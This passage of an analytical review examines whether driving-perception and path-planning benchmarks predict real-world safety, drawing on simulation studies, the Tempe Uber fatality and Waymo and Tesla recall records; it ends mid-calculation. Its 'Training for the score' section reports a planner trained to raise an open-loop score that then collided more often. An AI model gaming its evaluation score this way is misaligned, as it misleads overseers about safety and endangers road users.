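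The test is weak evidence that NDS-USC would rank unrelated detectors correctly, though, because ten of the 12 models are retrained copies of one detector, PGD. Five of the copies were trained further with an ordinary objective and five with an objective that favours boxes enclosing the whole object. The two groups have nearly the same average NDS (50.7% and 50.9%), but their average USC differs by almost 3 points (75.7% and 78.5%). Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between these two groups. The copies trained to enclose whole objects hit fewer pedestrians, which is a useful finding about training.

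The set-up also favours USC. A box that starts too near can only make this car brake earlier, and the test measures only the collision rate, so a needless stop carries no penalty. Nobody outside the group that designed USC appears to have repeated the parking test.

In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues restate these correlations and build a forecast on them. They assume an intersection with 5.48 collisions a year and ask how many would remain if roadside sensors improved the cars' detection by 7.5 points of mAP, with boxes matched by EC-IoU. The expected reduction is the gain in score times a slope:

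$$\Delta_{\text{collisions}} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{collisions}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}\,\Delta_{\text{score}} = 0.8 \times \frac{2.34}{5} \times 7.5 = 2.81$$

That would cut collisions by half, to 2.67 a year. The 0.8 is a cautious reading of the parking test, and the 5 is a typical spread of benchmark scores. The 2.34 is the square root of 5.48 and measures how much the yearly count would vary by chance at one intersection with the same cars. The slope should instead use how much collision rates differ between detectors, which no one has measured at intersections. Liao and colleagues call the result an initial estimate that relies on strong assumptions, and it is best treated as an illustration.

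### When two scores disagree

Two further studies often come up as evidence on which metric is best. Both compare scores with each other and involve no driving.

Guo and colleagues calculated PKL for all entries to the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between mAP and PKL was 0.93 across all entries, but only 0.47 among those above 0.45 mAP. They conclude that the top of the leaderboard would look very different if it were based on PKL.

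Restriction of range could account for most of this drop. The formula for *r_u* strictly applies to Pearson's coefficient, but as a rough guide, it turns 0.93 into 0.47 when the spread of scores shrinks to about a fifth. The full field was very wide and included two entries with an mAP of zero. The low correlation among the top entries is still real, so a developer's choice of metric can decide which detector wins. But the correlation does not show which metric is right. If mAP and PKL rank two detectors differently, at least one metric misranks their danger, and only outcome data can show which.

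The breakdown by type of scene suggests why they part ways. For a leading lidar-based detector called Noah:

| Scenes | mAP (higher is better) | PKL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Rain | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Ego vehicle standing still | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Ego vehicle at up to 2 m/s | 0.65 | 1.15 |

The detector correctly found far fewer objects at night, yet PKL improved. The researchers suggest that planning is easier at night because there is less traffic. When the car is standing still, the planner often has nothing to decide, so detection errors hardly change the plan. At intersections, which make up 30% of the frames, PKL got worse for all three detectors examined, while mAP stayed about the same. PKL therefore depends partly on how much the planner has to decide. As its designers intended, two detectors can swap ranks on PKL if one errs mostly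 at intersections and the other mostly at red lights.

Rønnestad and colleagues compared PKL with the Object Criticality Model, which weights each object by its current distance, its distance at closest approach and the time until that approach. They used both metrics to score car detections from one lidar detector, SSN, at 894 moments from nuScenes. For the Object Criticality Model, they combined safety-weighted recall and reliability-weighted precision into one number. Pearson's correlation between the two metrics was 0.21 and Spearman's was 0.32. When they deleted some nearby cars from the detections and looked only at scenes with at most four cars, the correlations rose to 0.58 and 0.60. When they added phantom detections, the correlations stayed between 0.20 and 0.29.

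The significance tests gave *p*-values as low as about one in 10²². With hundreds of data points, such a value only rules out a correlation of zero and doesn't show strong agreement. A coefficient of 0.21 means that one metric accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other.

The Object Criticality Model and PKL ranked two detectors, PointPillars and SSN, in opposite order in a scene where the ego vehicle turns right at an intersection while two cars pass in front of it. PointPillars reported two phantom objects close ahead of the ego vehicle, and SSN did not. SSN scored better on the Object Criticality Model (0.96 against 0.69, where higher is better), but PointPillars scored better on PKL (0.7 against 3.7, where lower is better). When the researchers added one more phantom to both detectors' output, PointPillars' PKL rose to 20.7, and SSN then scored better on PKL too. SSN's PKL even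 improved slightly, to 3.3, when they removed its correct detection of the nearest car.

These figures compare single moments, while a ranking of detectors averages over thousands. Two metrics that disagree about most moments can still rank detectors alike, because the disagreements may cancel out. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both PKL and the Object Criticality Model, because only the latter distinguishes missed objects from false detections. They conclude that both metrics indicate safety to some degree, because both scores got worse when they added errors near the car. AP would also get worse in that test.

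### Results from 2026

No one seems to have repeated the CARLA study on a similar scale. The nearest thing to a replication is a by-product of *Beyond the Benchmark*, whose main subject is adapting published models to new vehicles. Its researchers ran three camera-based detectors, each as released and after adaptation to the test vehicle's cameras. They passed the detections to two planners, PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner, and counted the share of test drives with an at-fault collision:

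| Detections | Vehicle mAP | Collisions, PDM-Closed | Collisions, Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| Detector 1, adapted | 0.450 | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Detector 2, adapted | 0.446 | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Detector 3, adapted | 0.405 | 12.7% | 27.2% |
| Detector 2, as released | 0.346 | 17.0% | 31.0% |
| Detector 3, as released | 0.204 | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| Detector 1, as released | 0.029 | 25.8% | 38.3% |

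Across the six sets of detections, mAP has a correlation of 0.95 with collisions under PDM-Closed and 0.81 under Diffusion Planner. This apparent confirmation of the CARLA result depends partly on one set with an mAP of only 0.029. Without that set, the correlation is 0.84 under PDM-Closed and only 0.18 under Diffusion Planner. Among the three best sets, the one with the lowest mAP had the fewest collisions under PDM-Closed, while the one with the highest mAP had the fewest under Diffusion Planner.

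Some of the disorder comes from Diffusion Planner, which often fails for reasons unrelated to perception. It had more collisions when given the true objects than with four of the six sets of detections, so no perception score could predict its collisions well. PDM-Closed is better for testing perception scores, and mAP predicted its driving fairly well, but the evidence is weak because it consists of five or six data points from a single 13 km drive.

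Upgrading one detector gave a similar result. Cong and Luong ran PDM-Closed on 12,146 situations from NAVSIM, first with a detector at 320 pixels and then at 640. The higher resolution worsened the result in 62% of the situations where it made a difference, but the total loss fell by 1.3% (interval from a 0.8% rise to a 3.3% fall). Other road users do not react in NAVSIM's short simulations, so they are a milder test than closed-loop driving.

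Better detectors also make the outcome harder to measure. Pham Cong and colleagues drove several perception pipelines along 155 routes in CARLA, three times each, and counted the collisions that earlier braking could have prevented, excluding side and rear impacts and cases where the need to brake arose too late. Each pipeline had between 2 and 8 such collisions in 465 runs. If two equally safe pipelines had ten collisions between them, a split of 8 to 2 or worse would occur about 11% of the time. The researchers therefore write that the experiment "characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety". A tester would need about 7,700 runs per pipeline, or 17 times as many as in this study, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a collision rate of 1.5% from one of 1%.

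## Whether scoring the planned path solves the problem

Perception scores only roughly predict how well a system drives, and some end-to-end systems output no objects to score. Developers of those systems often score the planned path instead, which is one step closer to the outcome. Whether path scores predict driving any better depends on what the developers compare the path with.

### Distance from a human driver's path

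The traditional path score is the displacement error. If *wₜ* is the human driver's recorded position at step *t* and *ŵₜ* the planned one, the error over *T* steps is

$$\text{displacement error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat w_t - w_t\rVert$$

Many papers score a planned path by its L2 error, which is its distance from the path the human driver took. This treats the recorded path as the only good one. Suppose the human brakes from 36 km/h and stops 1.5 m behind a queue. A plan that brakes the same way but 0.2 seconds later ends 2 m farther on and hits the last car. A plan that moves into a free lane 3.5 m to the side hits nothing but has the larger error.

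Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested a forerunner of this score in CARLA. They trained 45 networks to predict a steering angle from a camera image, while an automated expert supplied throttle and brake. They compared each network's squared steering error on recorded drives with its success rate in an unfamiliar town. Among the better half of the results, the correlation was only 0.39, probably in part because a narrower range of results lowers the correlation.

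Using absolute instead of squared error raised the correlation to 0.61. Keeping the squared error but testing on images from three cameras, two of them turned 30 degrees to the side, raised it to 0.77. The side cameras capture roughly the view from a car that has drifted off course, which recordings of human driving rarely contain. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it mistimed a turn. A mistake like this can last only a second, so it has little effect on an error averaged over hours of driving.

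On nuPlan, low displacement error was associated with worse driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared seven planners on two scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely the plan matches the human driver's path and heading over eight seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds in simulated traffic and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, poor progress and discomfort.

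| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | 38 | 77 |

Without PDM-Hybrid, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77. PDM-Open has the best open-loop score even though its only inputs are the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, so it would drive into a stopped car. IDM, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, has the worst open-loop score but drives better than all the purely learned planners.

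The clearest example is PDM-Hybrid, which takes PDM-Closed's path and uses a small network to adjust only the part more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller never uses that part, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, yet the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) says IDM may have an unfair advantage as a planner because the simulated traffic also follows IDM. But when Dauner and colleagues replayed the recorded traffic instead, IDM still scored 76, against 73 for the best learned planner. PDM-Closed has a different advantage, since it chooses among candidate paths with a formula much like the closed-loop score.

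### Planning without looking

On nuScenes, a planner can get a low displacement error without perception. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network on the car's own speed, acceleration and recent path, plus a command to go left, right or straight. Its average displacement error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading end-to-end system that uses cameras. VAD had fewer planned collisions (0.14% against 0.19%), but that difference amounts to two or three of 4,819 samples.

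The recent path was a questionable input, because a human had driven it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed it and got much the same result. They also counted how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road:

| Planner | Displacement error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
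| Own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

With blank images, VAD's detection score (NDS) fell from 45.5% to zero, but its displacement error rose by only 9 cm. Simulated rain cut NDS to 29.1% and did not increase collisions. Halving the speed reading, by contrast, raised the displacement error to 3.19 m. About 74% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where a car's current motion is a good guide to its next three seconds.

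The ranking changes in the last column, where both camera-based systems stay on the road better than the network with no view of it. UniAD's optional final step, which bends the path away from other road users, lowered planned collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop evaluation against these findings, arguing that the problem is the choice of test scenes and metrics. NAVSIM, which appeared the same month, changes both, so it is a fair test of that defence.

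### Scoring what the path would run into

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark that drops the comparison with the human's path. The system commits to a four-second path, and NAVSIM's brief simulation moves the car along it. The result is the PDM Score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, the family of planners to which PDM-Closed belongs:

$$\text{PDM Score} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

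NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is progress along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the time-to-collision ever drops below a threshold, and C measures comfort.

A smooth path that keeps its distance and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the same path clips a cyclist in its final half-second, NC is 0 and so is the whole score. If it clips a static object instead, the score is at most 0.46.

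A collision sets the score to zero only for that scene, and the benchmark averages over about 12,000 scenes. A planner that always makes 80% progress and never collides averages 0.917. One that makes 85% progress but hits someone in one scene out of a hundred averages 0.99 × 0.9375, or 0.928, and ranks higher. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a real example of this trade-off. Its best model scored 94.6 out of 100, almost the same as the human drivers' 94.8. The model's higher progress subscore (91.6 against 87.5) made up for its lower collision subscore (99.1 against 100).

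The PDM Score also can't be calculated from average subscores, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns. UniAD's average subscores would give 79.3, but its actual score is 83.4 because several failures often occur in the same scene.

NAVSIM also removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. A network given only the car's own motion then scored 65.6, well below the 83.4 to 84.0 of systems with cameras or lidar. Harder scenes and a better metric did make perception matter to the score again, so the defence of open-loop testing is sound on this point.

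The designers tested the PDM Score against nuPlan's closed-loop score with 151 planners. For every type of planner, it correlated with the closed-loop score better than the older open-loop score did. But the PDM Score is essentially a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score, so some agreement was to be expected. All the planners also had perfect perception, so the test didn't include perception errors, which are the ones that matter here.

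### Eight systems on two benchmarks

A more independent test compares NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short CARLA routes and 44 kinds of difficult situation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, by Wang and colleagues at Bosch, collected published results for eight systems tested on both:

| System | PDM Score | Collision subscore | Progress subscore | Driving Score |
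|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The PDM Score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score. Displacement error did not predict the Driving Score in a separate set of seven systems. The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36 for that set, and recalculating it from the published table gives −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1. With seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

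Among the parts of the PDM Score, progress had the strongest correlation with the Driving Score, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the collision subscore. Eight systems are too few to conclude that avoiding collisions in NAVSIM is only weakly related to driving performance. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% interval of −0.37 to 0.88 for the collision subscore, so the true correlation could be zero or strong. The interval for progress is 0.30 to 0.97. The collision result also depends heavily on SafeDrive, which has the best collision subscore but only the fifth-best Driving Score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for the collision subscore rises to 0.67.

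The Driving Score is also a flawed measure of harm because it rewards progress. Under CARLA's second-generation rules, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70. A cautious car that finishes its route with two such penalties and no collisions scores 49, one point less than a car that finishes after hitting a pedestrian. A path score that predicts the Driving Score well is therefore partly predicting how quickly the car drives rather than how much harm it does.

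The eight results in the table use Bench2Drive's own, milder rules, which report speed separately and relax the time limit. These changes raise Hydra-NeXt's score from 65.9 to 73.9. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's low rank to slow-driving penalties, but under these rules caution can lower a score only indirectly, for example when a car gets stuck and doesn't complete its route. The systems also differ in sensors and network size, and one model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

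### Training for the score

A correlation across existing systems does not guarantee that raising one system's score will improve its driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* trained a published planner on human driving from a new vehicle, then used reinforcement learning to raise a PDM-type score. The open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop tests the success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and the collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

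They trace this to how a car uses its plans. The score covers the whole path, but the car drives only the first part before it plans again. A plan that starts slightly too fast and slows down later can score well. If the car keeps replanning, it repeats the fast start and never reaches the part where it would slow down.

To fix this, the team carried the planner's own speed and position forward from one plan to the next during training, while still feeding it the recorded images. They also rewarded speed changes within the range of human drivers. The success rate rose to 95.2%. The result comes from one planner on one vehicle's data, but it is direct evidence that optimizing a path score can make a car more dangerous.

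### Newer benchmarks and human raters

The second version of NAVSIM tests whether a system can recover from its own deviations. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) first score a four-second path as before, then score the system again on synthetic camera images from positions near where the human ended up. They give most weight to the positions closest to the end of the system's own path, and multiply the scores from the two stages. Across 83 planners, the final score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The new score also adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and does not penalize violations that the human driver committed in the same scene.

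In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) rely on human judgement instead. The Waymo team selected 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, from situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. Experts rated three possible five-second paths in each test scene from 0 to 10, with at least one path rated above 6. The Rater Feedback Score measures how closely a system's path matches the paths the experts preferred.

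Unlike displacement error, expert ratings can score several different paths well. Raters can also accept a path that swerves partly off the road to avoid a crash, which would get a PDM Score of zero, and they can see that a path is bad without a labelled box around every bird. But the test is still open-loop, so it cannot catch the repeated fast start that caused collisions in *Beyond the Benchmark*. The ratings also reflect experts' opinions about danger rather than recorded danger.

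Other new benchmarks let the system drive. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes AlpaSim, which generates realistic camera images as the car moves. *WorkIng* (2026) tests planners in motorway work zones and found two whose Driving Scores differed by only 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, although one made more progress and drove less safely than the other. Replaying recorded drives could not show this difference because the recording fixes the car's progress.

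### Better perception inside an end-to-end system

In results so far, whether improving a system's internal perception improves its driving depends on the perception task and on how the planner uses it. *NAVSIM* reports that TransFuser's PDM Score stayed at 84.0 when it was retrained without its object-detection task, but fell to 81.6 without the task of drawing an overhead map. That drop is larger than the variation between three ordinary training runs, which scored from 83.3 to 84.4.

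Li and colleagues found that the benefit of adding a mapping task can also depend on the manoeuvre. Adding one to their simple planner raised its displacement error from 0.55 to 0.96 m but cut road-edge crossings from 4.26% to 2.60%. Planned collisions rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches and fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns. Because most of the test is straight driving, the averages obscure the improvement in turns, where the car most needs a map.

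*Divide and Merge* (2025) reports that better perception reduced planned collisions on nuScenes, and more so in UniAD than in SparseDrive. UniAD's planner explicitly uses the perceived objects to avoid collisions, so it benefits more from better perception. These results are open-loop, as are those from the SparseDrive experiment in which planned collisions fell while NDS got worse. The closest thing to a closed-loop test is Zhang and colleagues' work with TransFuser, where one pretrained vision model improved both the map and the driving in HUGSIM.

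*Divide and Merge* also suggests why gains in detection may stop helping. Beyond a certain level, a detector often improves by finding objects that are far away or partly hidden, and these are harder to forecast. This may be why a larger version of UniAD detected and tracked objects much better than the standard version but had a higher average error in predicting where other road users would go.

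## What crashes and recalls show about perception failures

Crash investigations and recall filings cover causes of harm that simulations leave out, such as a safety driver not watching the road. The most detailed public account of a perception failure is about a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber was travelling at about 72 km/h when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h and she died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct how its software had interpreted her, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

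| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
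| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected her early enough to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was still 74 m away, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. But the software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the history, so it had no speed for the object and usually treated it as stationary. When a class lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. It did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, stopping in time would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s², which exceeded the software's limit of 7 m/s².

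The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Classifying her correctly might not have saved her either, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk. It could use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

### What a benchmark would have registered

The wrong class would have lowered average precision (AP), because detection benchmarks match boxes class by class, and every frame would have counted as a missed pedestrian. But a lidar that turns 20 times a second produces only about 112 frames in 5.6 seconds. In a test set with 100,000 labelled pedestrians, missing the pedestrian in all 112 frames would lower recall by about 0.1 percentage points.

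AP also would not have reflected the changing classifications that erased her history. A detector that called her a bicycle in every frame would have had the same recall for pedestrians, but the software would have kept her history and might have detected that she was moving sideways. A tracking score that penalizes gaps and broken tracks comes closer to measuring this fault. The most direct measure is the error in the predicted path, provided the test recordings include people who cross away from crosswalks.

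Kaul and colleagues' criticality metric measures how hard a car would have to brake for an undetected object. The error would have fallen in its highest danger class, but only if the evaluators counted a misclassified person as missed. If they matched boxes by position alone, they would have found little wrong, because the car tracked her until the crash.

### The causes outside perception

When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car still could not have stopped in time, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. False detections thus contributed to the death indirectly, by giving engineers a reason to weaken the response to real objects. Metrics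 that score each error separately do not measure this effect.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo simulated how that braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's path. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the braking would probably have performed worse in reality.

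The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She looked down for most of the last six seconds, and investigators concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing, and weak state oversight.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible given how early the car detected the pedestrian.

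### Objects that the car detected and drove into

Later cases include failures that even a perfect detection score would not rule out. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score", and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The car had therefore detected the pole but underestimated the damage that hitting it would do.

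The blog Safe Autonomy (2024) asked how such a low score got through reviews, simulation and road tests. It suggested that the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only when it pulled over next to a pole. The recall covered 672 vehicles, and Waymo had updated their software and maps by 6 June 2024.

A similar failure occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted driving where fast roads were likely to flood. In May it was still developing a final remedy.

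Public records often do not show whether a driving system missed an object or detected it but underestimated the danger. For example, Waymo cars had 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and late 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025). Nobody was hurt, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* gives no cause.

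NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six drove past ramp closure signs they had not recognized. Near San Francisco, seven drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes the defect to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving priority to other hazards, or to both. All 3,871 affected vehicles had new software by 29 June 2026.

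### Missed vehicles and needless braking

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns crashes in which the system may have failed to detect what was ahead. FSD is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs a supervising driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

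AP would count those vehicles as misses only if the test recordings contained similar glare or dust. It does not measure whether a system detects that its view is degraded, and failure to detect this is the defect under investigation. The count of nine crashes may also be too low, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In July, it sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

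Needless braking has caused less documented harm. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Teslas, of which about 25,900 (3.7%) drew complaints. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing ahead, often on sunny roads with shadows. Those losses, equal to 4.5 to 8.9 m/s, are well above the 2.5 m/s at which Kaul and colleagues start to class a phantom as critical. Yet NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the case in June 2026, citing "a low demonstrated hazard", but did not rule out a defect.

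This supports metrics that penalize a missed object more than a phantom object. It does not show that phantoms are harmless in a driverless car, because these drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator and the cars never came to a complete stop. A complete stop on a freeway is more dangerous. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, August 2026) reports a fatal rear-end crash in Mesa, Arizona, weeks after a similar death in Florida. The two deaths are not yet evidence that phantoms cause fatal crashes, because a car can stop for other reasons.

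These cases show that certain kinds of error matter, but none shows that a benchmark ranked two perception models in the wrong order. Proving this would require both models' scores and evidence that the higher-scoring one caused more harm in comparable driving. The filings contain no benchmark scores, and nobody knows what another model would have done in the same situation. Investigators also usually start from a crash or a complaint, so their files provide little evidence of how often the same error has no consequences.

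### How Waymo's crash rate compares with that of human drivers

Crash rates avoid this selection problem by counting every mile, including the uneventful ones. Raw crash counts can mislead when a fleet is growing. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell.

The latest figures from Waymo, published in September 2026, cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June. Compared with human drivers, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's safety data page gives more detail for the 220.6 million miles up to March:

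| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 82–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes behind each rate (about 156, 66 and 3) and treat the human rate as exact. The last is wide because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo's reduction in serious crashes was 92% at 170 million miles, according to Hawkins (2026). It has since risen to 94% and then 95%, but changes this small could easily be due to chance.

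The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar streets in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, but it does not adjust for the time of day. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of replacing today's drivers, but it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

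Reporting rules also differ, because Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, while the human figures come from police reports. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be 2.66 and Waymo's reduction would be 73% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction to the human rates for serious crashes and airbag deployments, so those two reductions may be understated.

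The percentage reduction also depends heavily on the city. Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little, from 0.57 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.93 in Atlanta, while the human rate ranges from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. As a result, the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage for Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

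Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison would not cover a crash in one of the freeway construction zones.

All this is good evidence that Waymo's whole system causes fewer injuries than the average driver, but we can infer little about perception from it, because crash rates also depend on planning, maps, remote assistance and other people's driving. For example, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes include those in which another driver ran into the Waymo, which a better detector can rarely prevent.

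### Why serious crashes cannot rank two models quickly

Suppose a company wants to use road crashes to choose between two perception models. If serious crashes happen independently at a rate *λ* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−*λm*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

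A fleet must therefore drive 13 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate is below the human rate of 0.23 per million miles. To show that its rate is below Waymo's current rate, about 0.014 per million, it would need to drive about 220 million miles without one.

Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, before the fatal crash. The company's records of earlier crashes in automated mode show no collisions with pedestrians. But 560,000 miles without a serious crash only puts the serious-crash rate below 5.4 per million miles, a limit about 45 times the human rate on Phoenix streets.

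Ranking two models takes far more driving than testing one against a fixed limit, because chance affects both counts. The square root of a crash count has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever the rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model must therefore drive about

$$m = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times \tfrac12}{(\sqrt{\lambda_A}-\sqrt{\lambda_B})^2}$$

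miles. If model A crashes at Waymo's current rate, the distances are:

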